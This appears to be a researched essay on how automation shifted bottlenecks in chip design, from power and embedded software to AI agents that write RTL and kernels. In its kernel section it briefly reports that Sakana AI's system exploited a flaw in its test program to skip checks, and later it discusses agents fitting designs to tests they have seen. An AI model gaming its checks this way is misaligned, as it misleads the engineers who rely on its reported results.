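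Power became a bottleneck mostly because of physics. Leakage would have kept engineers from lowering voltages further even if they had still drawn every gate by hand. Power had also been a problem before logic synthesis spread. In the early 1980s, chips built with an older technology, nMOS, were reaching 10 watts, which was high for the time. The industry switched to CMOS, which cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. When CMOS reached its own limit twenty years later, no comparable replacement was ready.

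Designers' choices brought chips to the power limit sooner. The National Research Council blames the power problem primarily on clock frequencies that rose faster than Dennard's rules assumed. Some of that speed came from better circuit optimisation, aided by software, and synthesis made it practical to fill a chip with more gates. In portable devices, the battery limited power use even while voltages were still falling. *Speakers cite trouble spots for SoC, mobile designs* (Maisen, 2001) reports that the chairman of NEC Electronics was already warning about rising power consumption in mobile devices.

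Power is therefore weak evidence that automating one stage of design makes the next stage the bottleneck. Work did move to timing and verification, but largely because engineers had added power supplies, switches and operating modes to get around a physical limit. This would count as automation moving the bottleneck only if chips designed with less automation would have avoided the limit for much longer, and the exponential rise in leakage makes that unlikely.

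## Embedded software

When power limits pushed processor makers towards several slower cores, programmers had to divide the work among them. Software was already a large part of developing a chip. A system-on-chip needs programs to do anything useful, and engineers have to write or adapt some of them for almost every new chip.

### What a chip needs before anyone can sell it

The boot code runs first. It starts the clocks, sets up the memory and loads the operating system. Drivers then let the operating system control the chip's other blocks, such as a radio or a camera interface. Many blocks contain small processors of their own, which run firmware, such as a program that determines when to lower the supply voltage. Customers who write their own applications also need a compiler, which translates their programs into the chip's instructions, and libraries of routines tuned to the hardware.

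Drivers depend on small details of the hardware. In the memory-sharing example, a timer guarantees that a processor eventually gets access. Suppose the driver sets the timer by writing a number to address 4096, but the RTL designers then move the timer to address 4100 to make room for another register. The driver now writes to the wrong register. The hardware team's tests still pass because they use the new address, and the programmers' tests pass because they use the old one. The mistake appears only when someone runs the driver on the chip or an accurate model of it.

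For a long time, programmers did most of this work after the first chips arrived, because simulation was too slow. The table shows how long an operating system that needs five billion clock cycles would take to boot at some typical, rounded speeds.

| Where the software runs | Cycles per second | Time to boot |
|---|---|---|
| RTL simulator | 1,000 | 58 days |
| Emulator | 1 million | 83 minutes |
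| Virtual prototype | 100 million | 50 seconds |
| Finished chip | 1 billion | 5 seconds |

Intel's complete model of the Pentium 4, which ran at about four cycles a second, would have taken 40 years. Even 83 minutes is awkward for a programmer who may have to restart the system dozens of times a day.

### Hardware and software costs

The 2001 roadmap put software at 80% of embedded-system costs, which seems to clash with later figures. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) estimated that its reference chip for portable devices cost $25.7 million in hardware design and $14.1 million in software, or 35% of the total. The same document still said that software could account for 80% or more.

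The $14.1 million pays only for software closely tied to the chip, while the 80% refers to a whole embedded system, including the applications. If the chip's hardware design were the only hardware cost in a product, and software made up 80% of the total, the product would cost $128.5 million to develop, including $102.8 million for software. The chip company's $14.1 million would be about a seventh of the software cost, and work by other programmers would account for the rest.

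The 80% figure is probably a rule of thumb, since it hardly changed in ten years even though the roadmap said demand for software was exploding.

The chip-level estimates changed much more. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Design* (2007) reported that software cost more than hardware for the first time in the history of SoC design. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Design* (2009) expected software costs to keep rising, as the third row shows.

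| Year of the chip | Edition | Hardware | Software | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2007 | $15.5M | $24.0M | 61% |
| 2009 | 2009 | $15.7M | $29.6M | 65% |
| 2011 (forecast) | 2009 | $19.4M | $56.4M | 74% |
| 2011 | 2011 | $25.7M | $14.1M | 35% |

The 2011 estimate for software is exactly a quarter of the forecast made two years earlier. The drop seems to come from one line in the 2011 edition's table of productivity gains, which lists a 300% improvement in software development that year from virtual prototypes. A 300% improvement means each programmer does four times as much, so the cost falls to a quarter. Without that line, the software estimate would have been $56.4 million, or 69% of the total.

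The reported three-quarters fall in software costs is weak evidence that software had stopped being a bottleneck, because nobody had observed the fall. ITRS had asked the research firm Gartner to calibrate its productivity gains, but the appendix gives no measurements for this one. The 2007 edition didn't list virtual prototypes among the coming improvements, and the next large software gain it forecast after 2009 was from a compiler for parallel chips in 2013.

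### The forecast of a 32-fold gap

The roadmap also contained a much more alarming forecast. According to ITRS, the demand for software was doubling every 10 months, while productivity in hardware-dependent software, such as drivers, doubled only every five years. In five years, demand would double six times and productivity once:

2⁶ / 2¹ = 32

Demand for embedded software doubles every 10 months, while programmers' productivity doubles every five years, so the number of programmers needed doubles every year. A company that needed 40 programmers for a chip would need 1,280 for its successor five years later.

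The roadmap's own cost estimates don't fit these rates. If software costs had grown with the gap, they would have risen from $24.0 million in 2007 to $96 million in 2009, more than three times the roadmap's estimate for that year. The cost model also assumed that software productivity would rise about 30-fold between 2001 and 2011, doubling every two years instead of every five. The slower rate may apply only to the software closest to the hardware, but the model was meant to estimate the cost of that same software.

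The forecast didn't match what happened either. A gap that doubled every year from 2007 would have grown more than 500,000-fold by 2026, making it impossible to ship a phone. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification Fails To Keep Up*, a panel discussion on falling first-silicon success, Frank Schirrmeister of the EDA company Synopsys put software at about half the cost, depending on the application. That is only one executive's estimate, but it is in the same range as the roadmap's figures for chips almost twenty years earlier.

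Companies closed much of the gap by reusing code. If a new product contains 32 times as much software as its predecessor, but 97% of it comes from an existing operating system and libraries, the programmers write about as much new code as before. Reuse works less well for drivers and boot code, which have to match the new chip's registers, though teams can often adapt a driver if the block it controls hasn't changed much.

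The two growth rates were therefore a poor guide to how many programmers a project would need, much as the number of states in a chip is a poor guide to how many verification engineers it needs. Both estimates wrongly count every addition as new work.

### How hardware teams passed work to programmers

ITRS attributed part of the software problem to hardware designers having become more productive by filling chips with memory and copies of processor cores. These add functions only if somebody writes more software. Designing eight identical cores takes little more effort than designing one, as IBM's engineers found when they verified the POWER7. But a program written for one core doesn't automatically run faster on eight.

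ITRS listed the design of concurrent software, which splits work across several cores, among its long-term "grand challenges". To sharpen a photograph on a phone, for example, a programmer can give each of eight cores a strip of the image. The pixels at the edge of one strip depend on those in the next, so the cores have to exchange data and wait for one another. If one core changes a pixel before its neighbour has read the old value, the result is wrong, and this error may appear only once in a thousand runs.

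Embedded software is a better example of bottleneck migration than power, because the method that saved hardware designers' time created work for programmers. Between 2007 and 2009, the estimated cost of hardware barely changed, while that of software rose by $5.6 million. Amdahl's law alone doesn't explain that rise, since it would predict that software's share grows while its cost stays the same.

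Copying cores is design reuse, which is not quite the same as automation, and companies also had a separate reason to do it, which was power. Customers also wanted more functions, and software was already expensive in 2001, before the switch to multicore processors. The roadmap is inconsistent about how multicore chips affect programmers, since its table attributes a doubling of software productivity in 2009 to identical cores.

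### Starting before the chip exists

A virtual prototype is a program that imitates a chip as programmers see it. It carries out the processor's instructions and responds correctly when software reads or writes a register, but it doesn't simulate the gates. Many virtual prototypes don't simulate individual clock cycles either. An RTL simulator takes many steps to read a block of data from memory, as signals change on dozens of wires. A virtual prototype can copy the data in one step, which is why it can be many thousands of times faster.

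It can also be ready much earlier, because engineers can write it from the specification while others are still working on the RTL. A project might go as follows:

| Event | Software starts with the chip | Software starts with a virtual prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual prototype ready | – | Month 6 |
| Tape-out | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| First chips arrive | Month 21 | Month 21 |
| Software work left at that point | 12 months | 4 months |
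| Product ready | Month 33 | Month 25 |

The product is ready eight months earlier, but the programmers still do 12 months of work. The company may spend more in total, since somebody has to write the virtual prototype and update it whenever the specification changes. The main benefit is therefore an earlier launch, although ITRS's cost model treats it as a fourfold saving in labour. Programmers do save some time because they can pause the prototype and inspect every register, which is hard to do on a real chip, but starting early is no reason to expect a fourfold saving.

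The stage that determines the launch date also changes. In the first column, programmers spend a year finishing the product after the chips arrive. In the second, they do most of their work during the hardware design, so a two-month delay in tape-out is likely to delay the launch by nearly two months. Writing drivers faster would then have little effect on the launch date unless it also shortened the last four months.

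Those last months are hard to eliminate. A virtual prototype follows the specification, so if the specification puts the timer at address 4096, the prototype does too, even if the RTL designers have moved it. It usually can't show whether a program is fast enough or how much power the program uses. An emulator runs the actual RTL and would expose the wrong address, but it can't be used until the RTL is nearly complete, and it is too slow for long programs. Teams therefore tend to write drivers on the virtual prototype, check them against the RTL on an emulator, and tune speed and power on the finished chip.

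Engineers disagree about how much of the complete system they can check before tape-out. Dinesha Rao of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that the best way to run system-level tests was on finished silicon, since teams had no adequate way to run them earlier. Dave Kelf, who heads the verification company Breker, argued in the same publication's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* that running real workloads wasn't enough. A real program uses the chip as its author intended, and may never trigger a rare conflict between two blocks. Kelf thought verification involving firmware was still immature compared with testing single blocks. Cadence and Breker both sell products for system-level testing.

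The problem the roadmap described may now be reversing. Mohan Dhene of the chip company Alphawave Semi, who was on the same panel as Rao, said that for the first time hardware was failing to keep up with the requirements of software. Schirrmeister wasn't convinced, and said that new chip architectures built for particular workloads complicated the comparison.

### Repairing hardware with software

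Engineers also use software to work around bugs that hardware verification missed. If a chip gives a wrong result whenever two blocks use the memory at once, the company can correct the design and manufacture the chip again, or it can change the driver so that the two blocks never use the memory at the same time. Changing the driver takes days or weeks instead of months, though it may make the chip slower.

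Companies often work around chip bugs in software. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that every company building chips for its own systems had at some point told him, "If we can fix it in software, it's not a bug." Schirrmeister joked that he had never seen a functionally correct chip, only chips that were correct if programmers followed a list of things to avoid. He recalled companies that had almost failed because of a faulty chip but survived by persuading programmers not to use certain combinations of functions.

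Such repairs make the survey figures harder to interpret. A company that sells chips to others may order a respin for a fault that a phone maker would work around in a driver, so first-silicon success depends partly on who controls the software. Software repairs also leave programmers to deal with verification mistakes, and a count of respins doesn't include that work.

Firmware can also cause respins, although most of it is easy to replace. Boot code is an exception because part of it is often stored in read-only memory built into the chip, and changing that part requires a new manufacturing run. Firmware can also reveal missing hardware. If the power management program needs a block's temperature and the block has no sensor, rewriting the program won't help.

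Siemens EDA reports that 97% of IC/ASIC projects in the 2026 survey had at least one embedded processor, so nearly every chip now needs its own software. It also describes firmware as a more visible cause of respins than before, but its summaries don't include a percentage.

SemiWiki reports older figures for FPGA projects, in which firmware was involved in 31% of the bugs that reached production, compared with 53% for logic and functional errors and 29% for clocking. Companies could usually correct these bugs without making a new chip, so the 31% can't be used to estimate firmware's share of respins.

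The increase in firmware problems may also partly reflect who answered the survey. Siemens EDA thinks its new recruitment method, used since 2024, brought in more people responsible for whole systems. An engineer who tests complete products is more likely to come across a firmware fault than one who checks a single block. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA suggests that what teams must verify may have grown faster than the usual definition of verification. That would fit a bottleneck at the boundary between hardware and software, which neither team fully controls, but the survey can't show how often projects fail there.

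### AI accelerators and AI-written kernels

AI accelerators depend heavily on kernels, short programs that carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on many small processing units at once. A kernel has to split the data so that every unit stays busy and rarely waits for memory. The best split depends on the chip, so a kernel tuned for one accelerator may run slowly on another.

AMD's MI300X shows how much software can matter. On paper, the chip could do about 1,307 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training, 32% more than the 989 trillion of Nvidia's H100. But when the research firm SemiAnalysis tested matrix multiplication in late 2024, the MI300X reached about 620 trillion, 14% less than the H100's 720 trillion or so. The testers also ran into so many software bugs that they needed special versions of the software and help from AMD's engineers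 to train models.

SemiAnalysis concluded that software was holding back the MI300X as a chip for training. Software may not have been the only cause, since heat and memory can also keep a chip below its theoretical speed, and the firm thought Nvidia had better networking between chips. Microsoft and Meta used the MI300X to run finished models, which requires a narrower set of kernels. But Nvidia's customers had many years' worth of libraries and tools to draw on, and AMD couldn't make up for that just by designing a faster chip.

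AI systems can now write kernels. On *KernelBench*, a set of 250 tasks that Stanford researchers published in February 2025, the best models at the time matched the speed of the widely used PyTorch library in fewer than 20% of cases without further help. Three months later, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly propose and test changes to a program, had sped up by 23% an important kernel used to train its Gemini models. The company said such work took days instead of weeks with AlphaEvolve.

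The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. If "23% faster" means the kernel did 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time fell by about 19%. The kernel would then have taken up roughly 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law, even a kernel that ran instantly would have shortened training by only about 5%.

Kernels are also unusually easy for an AI system to improve, because a program can check each new version's results against those of a slower version and time how long it takes to run. But in February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced large speedups from its kernel-writing system, then found that the system had exploited a flaw in the test program to avoid some of the checks.

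A driver for a new chip has no earlier version to compare against. If the specification gives an outdated address for the timer, a driver that an AI system writes from it in an hour will fail, and engineers will still need an emulator or the chip itself to find out why.

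## AI tools in chip design since 2020

EDA companies now sell programs that search for better layouts, and language-model agents can write RTL, test it and take it through layout. If engineers no longer have to wait for a colleague to finish a block or try another layout, another step will hold them up. A few published designs give the best evidence of which step that might be, because most speed figures for commercial tools come from the companies selling them.

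### Searching for a better layout

A place-and-route program has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the gates and how much effort to spend on slow paths. Twenty settings with three options each would give about 3.5 billion combinations. If one run takes ten hours, 100 computers would need about 40,000 years to try them all.

Engineers used to try a few combinations of design-tool settings that had worked on earlier chips. A machine-learning program instead runs a batch of combinations, compares the speed, power and area of the resulting layouts, and uses the results to choose the next batch. If each batch of 100 takes 10 hours and the program finds good settings after three batches, the search takes 30 hours. A similar program can arrange the large blocks on a chip by trying many arrangements, scoring each one, and learning which choices tend to score well.

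Synopsys introduced its search program, DSO.ai, in 2020. Tom's Hardware lists arranging the large blocks and place and route among its uses.

Each trial is still a full run of the conventional layout program, so engineers wait for the runs to finish. The search also can't fix a path with too much logic for one clock cycle, because layout settings don't change the RTL.

### Agents that write RTL

An agent, which is a language model with software that lets it use other programs, can change the RTL. *AIChipBench* (2026) tests agents that read the project's files, write RTL, run simulation and synthesis, and use the results to revise their code. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) divides the work among several agents, including one that tests the RTL and another that takes it through OpenLane 2, a conventional open-source layout flow.

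Suppose the timing report shows a path is 280 picoseconds too slow. The agent can add a register halfway along the path, which splits the work between two clock cycles. The result arrives a cycle later, so the agent also has to change the logic that uses it and rerun the tests. An agent can do all this in one loop, whereas in a large company the change might pass between three teams.

### A processor in 12 hours

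The best-documented example is VerCore, a simple processor that an agent took from a written specification to a finished layout in 12 hours. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) published the specification and excerpts from the agent's working documents in *Design Conductor*. They work for Verkor, which developed the agent.

The 219-word specification asked for a processor that handles each instruction in five steps, takes at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average, and runs at 1.6 gigahertz if possible. The team also supplied manuals, programming tools and Spike, which simulates what a processor should do with each instruction in RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. After that, people did nothing except stop the run once it had used a certain amount of text from the language model.

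The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote and tested each block. Next it ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with Spike's. In one test, the third value the processor stored was wrong. The agent traced the error to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and carried it out instead of discarding it.

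Timing caused further rounds of changes. The agent often began with logic that made paths too long, and found the problem only in the timing results. Once it tried to divide the processor's work into more steps before looking for a simpler explanation. Another time it wrongly reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make a path faster. It took two ways of handling branches all the way to layout to choose between them.

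The final version met timing at 1.48 gigahertz, 7.5% below the target. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. They don't report how much of the 12 hours went to writing RTL, testing and timing.

Nobody had manufactured VerCore when Tom's Hardware covered it. The paper describes the layout as ready for tape-out, but the agent used ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no foundry offers. A real chip would need a new layout and timing check.

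VerCore was also unusually easy to verify because Spike could supply the right answer for any test program. Some people in the industry objected that the language model had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in its training data. Krishna and colleagues reject this objection, but their next design was a better test of it.

### An accelerator in 80 hours

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that an updated agent had produced a much larger design, VerTQ. This accelerator compresses the data a language model keeps about earlier text, using a method that Google had announced in March 2026. The team knew of no existing hardware for the method. They gave the agent about a page of instructions, the description of the method and a software version of it. In about 80 hours, the agent planned the accelerator, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced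 a layout for an FPGA.

Verification and timing closure cost the team the most in language model fees. Much of the debugging concerned rounding. The agent had used 16-bit numbers where it could and 32-bit numbers where it had to, so VerTQ's results differed slightly from the software's. The agent had to trace every difference to its cause. Most were acceptable, but one came from a formula for exponentials that was sometimes badly wrong.

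The agent spent most of its effort on verification, even for a small block that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers. It generated 918,000 tests, which cover only about one in 20 trillion of the possible pairs of numbers. The agent also searched the layout program's settings, much as a learned search program does, and reached a clock speed of 896 megahertz, above the target of 800.

The agent didn't have enough computers to test VerTQ as fully as the team wanted. It could simulate a complete language model only with a context of 64 tokens, which is a few dozen words. The team thought an emulator or a large group of servers might allow 32,000. Writing RTL faster doesn't relieve this shortage. NVIDIA, which sells both CPUs and graphics processors, still describes CPUs as essential for critical simulation and verification work, even though graphics processors have sped up many other design programs.

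Krishna and colleagues also found that "human review is the major bottleneck". The only remedy they had found was for designers to think through the main power, performance and area limits before the agent starts. They describe one company's experience and give no figures for review time, but other projects also keep people in charge of approval. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and verified the RTL, while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop.

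### The agents on sale

The three large EDA companies all announced agents in 2026. The speed figures in this table are claims by the companies or their customers.

| Company | Agent | Main tasks | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | AgentEngineer | Verification, layout, analog design, manufacturing and simulation | Up to 50 times faster verification |
| Cadence | ChipStack AI Super Agent | Writing and verifying RTL | Up to 4 times faster verification of three blocks |
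| Siemens | Fuse EDA AI Agent | Writing tests, debugging, layout, timing and manufacturing checks | Measuring cell libraries more than 10 times faster |

Synopsys (2026) announced its verification agent in July. The company called coverage closure, the work of getting tests to reach every situation on the coverage list, one of the most significant bottlenecks in verification. The agent writes a test plan, runs the tests, looks for situations they missed and investigates failures. Synopsys compared it with "traditional verification workflows" but didn't give the design or the number of engineers. Customers were still evaluating the agent at the time.

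*Synopsys Powers Autonomous Engineering with a Broad Portfolio of Long-Horizon Agents*, the company's September announcement on Design & Reuse, repeats the 50-fold figure alongside a 30% rise in productivity. The two figures may come from different customers. They would also be consistent if the agent sped up work that had taken about a quarter of the engineers' time, since by Amdahl's law the remaining work would limit the total gain. Two days later, Synopsys and OpenAI announced a joint product, GPT-Synopsys (Synopsys, 2026).

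Cadence launched ChipStack in February 2026 to create and verify designs from specifications (Cadence, 2026). The fourfold figure comes from an engineer at the chip company Tenstorrent, whom CIMdata quotes from Cadence's announcement. He was describing formal verification during a three-month trial, so his claim is more specific than Synopsys's, but "up to" could mean that only one of the three blocks reached that figure.

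According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Siemens launches Fuse EDA AI Agent for automation*, the Siemens agent uses the company's existing programs: Questa One for tests and debugging, Aprisa for layout and timing, and Calibre to check that a layout follows the manufacturing rules.

### Why sign-off still depends on older tools

Sign-off is the set of final checks that a design must pass before tape-out. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that the agents from all three companies still "answer to older tools".

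*Siemens Upgrades Its AI Agent to Enable Self-Verifying Agentic AI EDA Workflows* (Hertz, 2026) explains why an AI agent's design changes need to be checked. A language model learns to produce plausible output, which may be wrong. A timing checker analyses a finished design using measured data and gives the same answer every time. If an agent proposes a larger gate to fix a slow path, the checker can calculate whether the path now meets the clock period. Without this check, the agent might base later changes on a mistake.

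The older tools can be wrong too, because they rely on gate delays engineers have measured and stored in library files. The eight-gate path in the earlier timing example met its 1,500-picosecond clock period with 20 picoseconds to spare. If the gates are 3% slower than the files list, the path takes about 1,518 picoseconds. The timing checker would still approve the design, but the chip would fail.

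Siemens now uses agents to produce these library files, and Hertz says the agents also verify them in the same loop. This could catch errors sooner, since engineers could check the files more often. But the timing check may then depend on data from another AI system, so engineers need to test that data against separate simulations or measurements.

### AI use and failed chips

Few companies seem to have an agent running the whole flow. In the 2026 Siemens EDA survey of 604 participants, 82.8% used AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification.

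The survey's definition of AI included older machine-learning and optimisation methods, so a team using a ten-year-old program to choose which tests to rerun could count as a user. The most common uses were debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage, and participants most often reported better productivity and faster debugging.

The main barriers were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or understanding the results. Cost was not among them. These barriers help explain the gap between 82.8% and 9.0%. An engineer can ask a language model to explain one failed test without changing anything else. But an agent that handles every failure needs access to the RTL, the specification, the test results and past bug records, which a company may keep in four separate systems.

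In the same survey, first-silicon success fell to 5%, but the survey data aren't enough to conclude that AI-written code is causing failures or that AI verification doesn't work. The survey had no AI adoption figures for earlier years, so nobody can check whether success fell as AI use rose. The success rate had also dropped between 2020 and 2022, before AI agents could have had much effect. Krishna and colleagues estimate that leading-edge chips take 18 to 36 months to develop, so work on many of the chips in the 2026 survey had probably begun before these agents went on sale.

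Teams with difficult projects may also be the most willing to try AI, which would make AI users look less successful even if the tools helped them. A direct comparison of users and non-users would also be inconclusive, because only about 16 participants reported first-silicon success. If AI made no difference and its use was equally common on chip projects, about three of the 16 would be non-users, too few to compare.

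The figures show that widespread use of AI had not yet restored the old success rate. AI may still be preventing many failures, since chips are becoming harder to design.

### If RTL becomes cheap

Writing RTL faster with agents could make verification a tighter bottleneck. If the number of bugs per line stays constant, as it did at IBM, ten times as much RTL will contain ten times as many bugs. Agents also make it easy to try more designs, and Krishna and colleagues expect teams of 100 people to split up and explore many designs at once.

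However, AI is automating verification at the same time. Synthesis programs in the 1980s turned RTL into gates but didn't look for mistakes in it. VerCore's agent, by contrast, wrote the tests, found the faulty jump and corrected it. Debugging, the most common use of AI in the survey, took 41% of verification engineers' time in 2020, so speeding it up could save a lot of work.

AI could shorten verification and still leave it a larger share of the work. Suppose a block takes four weeks to write and 12 to verify. AI makes the writing ten times as fast and the verification four times as fast, the best result Tenstorrent reported. The block now takes 3.4 weeks instead of 16, including three for verification. Verification's share of the time has risen from 75% to 88%, even though it takes nine fewer weeks. But if the team uses the time saved to design four versions and verifies them all, verification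 takes 12 weeks again.

The published designs suggest that AI can automate verification well when it has a trusted source of correct answers. VerCore had Spike, VerTQ had a software version of the same method, and the adder had a standard mathematics library. People had written all three beforehand. Many new chips have no such reference for the complete system, so somebody has to write one or judge the results.

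Tests that the agent has seen are also weaker evidence, because it can fit the design to them. *AIChipBench* therefore accepts a design only if it also passes tests that the agent never saw. Krishna and colleagues suggest that teams do more verification work in advance and give the agent a test of the complete design to work towards. This test would guide the agent, but the team would need different tests for the final check.

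Verification is therefore likely to remain a bottleneck for new designs, though engineers may spend less of that time writing tests and more of it deciding what the chip should do. In the memory-sharing example, the specification gives a processor access when its timer runs out, but doesn't cover what happens if both timers run out together. An agent might write RTL that always chooses processor A in that case, and a test that expects this. The RTL would pass the test even though processor B might never get access.

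## What the chip cases share and what drove the shifts

In every case so far, engineers sped up one kind of work and later found that another was the bottleneck. The table compares these cases. Each approximate date range starts when the faster method came into use and ends when engineers or the industry roadmap began to describe the new problem as a limit.

| What became faster | What became limiting | Years between | Main evidence | Rival cause |
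|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning control logic into gates | Drawing the datapath by hand | 8 (1985–1993) | Intel engineers' account of the Pentium | A more complex datapath |
| Logic synthesis | Timing closure | 7 (1990–1997) | Repeated passes between synthesis and layout | Wires slower relative to gates |
| Logic synthesis, place and route | Functional verification | 11 (1990–2001) | Staffing figures, surveys and the roadmap | Larger chips, and costlier bugs after the Pentium flaw |
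| Logic synthesis and circuit optimisation | Power | 14 (1990–2004) | Intel's cancelled processors | Supply voltage no longer falling |
| Reusing blocks and copying cores | Embedded software | Unclear, since software was already expensive in 2001 | The roadmap's cost estimates | Demand for more functions |
| Writing RTL with AI agents | Verification and human review | Less than 1 (2026) | Two designs from one company | Too few computers for simulation |

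The rows overlap because timing closure, verification and power all became bottlenecks after logic synthesis spread, and none of them went away when the next one arrived. Timing closure still took months in 2015, eleven years after Intel cancelled Tejas.

Every row also has a rival cause that could have operated without automation. Weighing that cause against automation requires a rough estimate of how much faster engineers became.

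### From 4,000 gates a year to 1.2 million

The longest series of figures comes from the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011), which measures designer productivity as the number of logic gates an average engineer can fully design in a year. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest put this at 4,000 gates in 1990 and estimated how much each later improvement added.

| Year | Improvement | Factor | Gates per designer-year |
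|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Place and route by the design team | 1.39 | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall-thin" engineers | 1.64 | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 4.4 | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 1.39 | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Combined synthesis and layout tools | 1.64 | 91,000 |
| 2003 | Combined RTL verification tools | 1.38 | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling above RTL | 1.6 | 200,000 |
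| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 3 | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical cores | 2 | 1,200,000 |

A "tall-thin" engineer can take a block from RTL to layout alone. Small blocks have 2,500 to 75,000 gates, and very large ones have more than a million. Virtual prototypes, the improvement for 2011, helped only programmers, so the hardware figure stayed at 1.2 million that year.

Together the factors multiply to 300, which is growth of about 31% a year. Reused blocks and identical cores account for this much of it:

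4.4 × 1.39 × 3 × 2 ≈ 37

Tools and working methods account for the rest:

1.39 × 1.64 × 1.64 × 1.38 × 1.6 ≈ 8

Most of the productivity gain came from reusing more of each chip's design. The measure counts a reused gate the same as a new one. If reused gates took no work, an engineer in 2011 would have designed about 33,000 new gates a year, and the other 1.17 million would have come from existing blocks and copied cores. Productivity in designing new logic would then have grown by 10% or 11% a year, a third of the headline rate.

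The gap between reuse and tools and methods depends on how the gains are combined and classified. Electronic Design's *Virtualization Innovations Drive Cost Optimization* attributes a 580% gain to reuse and 336% to tools and methods. It adds percentages to get these totals, but successive gains multiply, so two doublings make four times as much, not three. The article also counts identical cores as a design method. Under that classification, multiplying gives factors of about 18 for reuse and 16 for tools and methods, which is nearly even. ITRS itself lists "high reuse" among the benefits of identical cores, so they probably belong with reuse.

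The 1990 starting point also leaves out logic synthesis, which could have made the VAX 9000's logic design at most 4.3 times as fast. Multiplying 8 by this limit gives about 35, close to the 37 for reuse, but the limit applies only to logic design.

Reuse and automation aren't independent either. Bryant, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI* that descriptions close to the physical chip change with each manufacturing process, while higher-level ones tend to stay the same from product to product. A company that owns a block as RTL can rerun synthesis for the new process, but if it owns only the hand-drawn gates, engineers may have to redraw them. Some of the 37-fold gain from reuse therefore depended on synthesis.

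### How good the productivity figures are

The percentages look more like informed guesses than measurements. Gains of 38.9% and 63.6% each appear twice in the table, for very different improvements. The roadmap also kept forecast figures unchanged after the forecast dates had passed. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) forecast a 37.5% gain in 2003 from an "intelligent testbench", a program that divides a design into blocks and chooses how to verify each one. Ten years later, the table still listed a 37.5% gain for 2003 but attributed it to a different set of verification tools. The intelligent testbench was now listed under 2012, again with a 37.5% gain.

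A group of Japanese forecasters put productivity in 1999 at 360,000 gates a year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, which ITRS describes as 6 and 12 times the Dataquest figure. If a reused gate takes half as much work as a new one, as it does by their estimate, reuse could at most have doubled productivity, even on a chip made entirely of reused blocks. In the Dataquest figures, productivity rises about sixfold by 1999.

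Gate count may be the wrong measure of design work. Numetrics' *Measuring IC and ASIC Design Productivity* (2000) compared chip size with design effort and found that transistor count explained only about a tenth of the variation in effort between projects (R² = 0.105). Many large designs took less work than small ones. Analog circuits, for instance, usually take far more effort per transistor than digital ones.

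Numetrics was selling its own measure, which weighs features such as circuit type, timing constraints and reuse. That measure explained 52% of the variation. A better fit than transistor count's is expected, because the company chose the weights to reflect engineering effort. It doesn't say whether it tested them on new projects. But the weak result for transistor count is a good reason not to estimate the effort for any particular chip from its size.

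The 300-fold gain is still plausible as a rough trend. The split between reuse and tools is less certain because it depends on the individual steps.

### What the gain did to the cost of a chip

ITRS turns productivity into cost with a simple formula:

cost = (pay + tools) × gates ÷ gates per designer-year

Pay, including overheads, starts at $181,568 per engineer in 1990 and grows by 5% a year. Design software starts at $99,301 per engineer and grows by 3.9% a year. By 2001 they come to about $311,000 and $151,000, or $462,000 together. The roadmap's model chip that year, for a handheld organiser, had 3 million gates. At 91,000 gates per designer per year, its design took 33 designer-years and cost $15.2 million, within about 1% of ITRS's own figure.

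The 2011 column below uses the roadmap's later model chip for portable devices. ITRS doesn't list a total cost per designer-year for 2011, but we can get it by dividing the hardware cost by the designer-years.

| | 2001 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Gates on the model chip | 3 million | 48.9 million |
| Gates per designer-year | 91,000 | 1.2 million |
| Designer-years | 33 | 41 |
| Cost per designer-year | $0.46 million | $0.63 million |
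| Hardware design cost | $15.1 million | $25.7 million |
| Designer-years at 1990 productivity | 750 | 12,225 |
| Cost at 1990 productivity | $342 million | $7,708 million |

Engineers became 13 times as productive in those ten years, but the chip grew 16-fold, so the work needed to design it rose by about a quarter. Most of the increase in cost came from engineers and their software becoming more expensive.

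The bottom row is the actual cost multiplied by the gain in productivity, so it adds no evidence that the gain was real. It also doesn't measure money saved, because a company would surely have built a smaller phone chip rather than spend $7.7 billion on the design. ITRS makes a similar point when it warns that without new tools companies would have to settle for "less valuable content". At 1990 productivity, the 41 designer-years of 2011 would have produced about 163,000 gates.

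Even the figure of 33 designer-years is open to question. A requirements table in the 2001 roadmap calls for each member of a ten-person team to design 1.2 million transistors in a 12-month project. At ITRS's four transistors per gate, the team would design 3 million gates, the size of the model chip, in 10 designer-years. The lower figure is a requirement and the higher one an estimate of average practice, but both refer to 2001.

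The near-constant effort also comes partly from how the roadmap works. Its forecasters chose the size of the model chip, so the match with productivity doesn't show what companies did. But surveys of real projects also suggest that effort grew slowly, with the average number of design engineers rising from 7.8 in 2007 to 10.3 in 2020.

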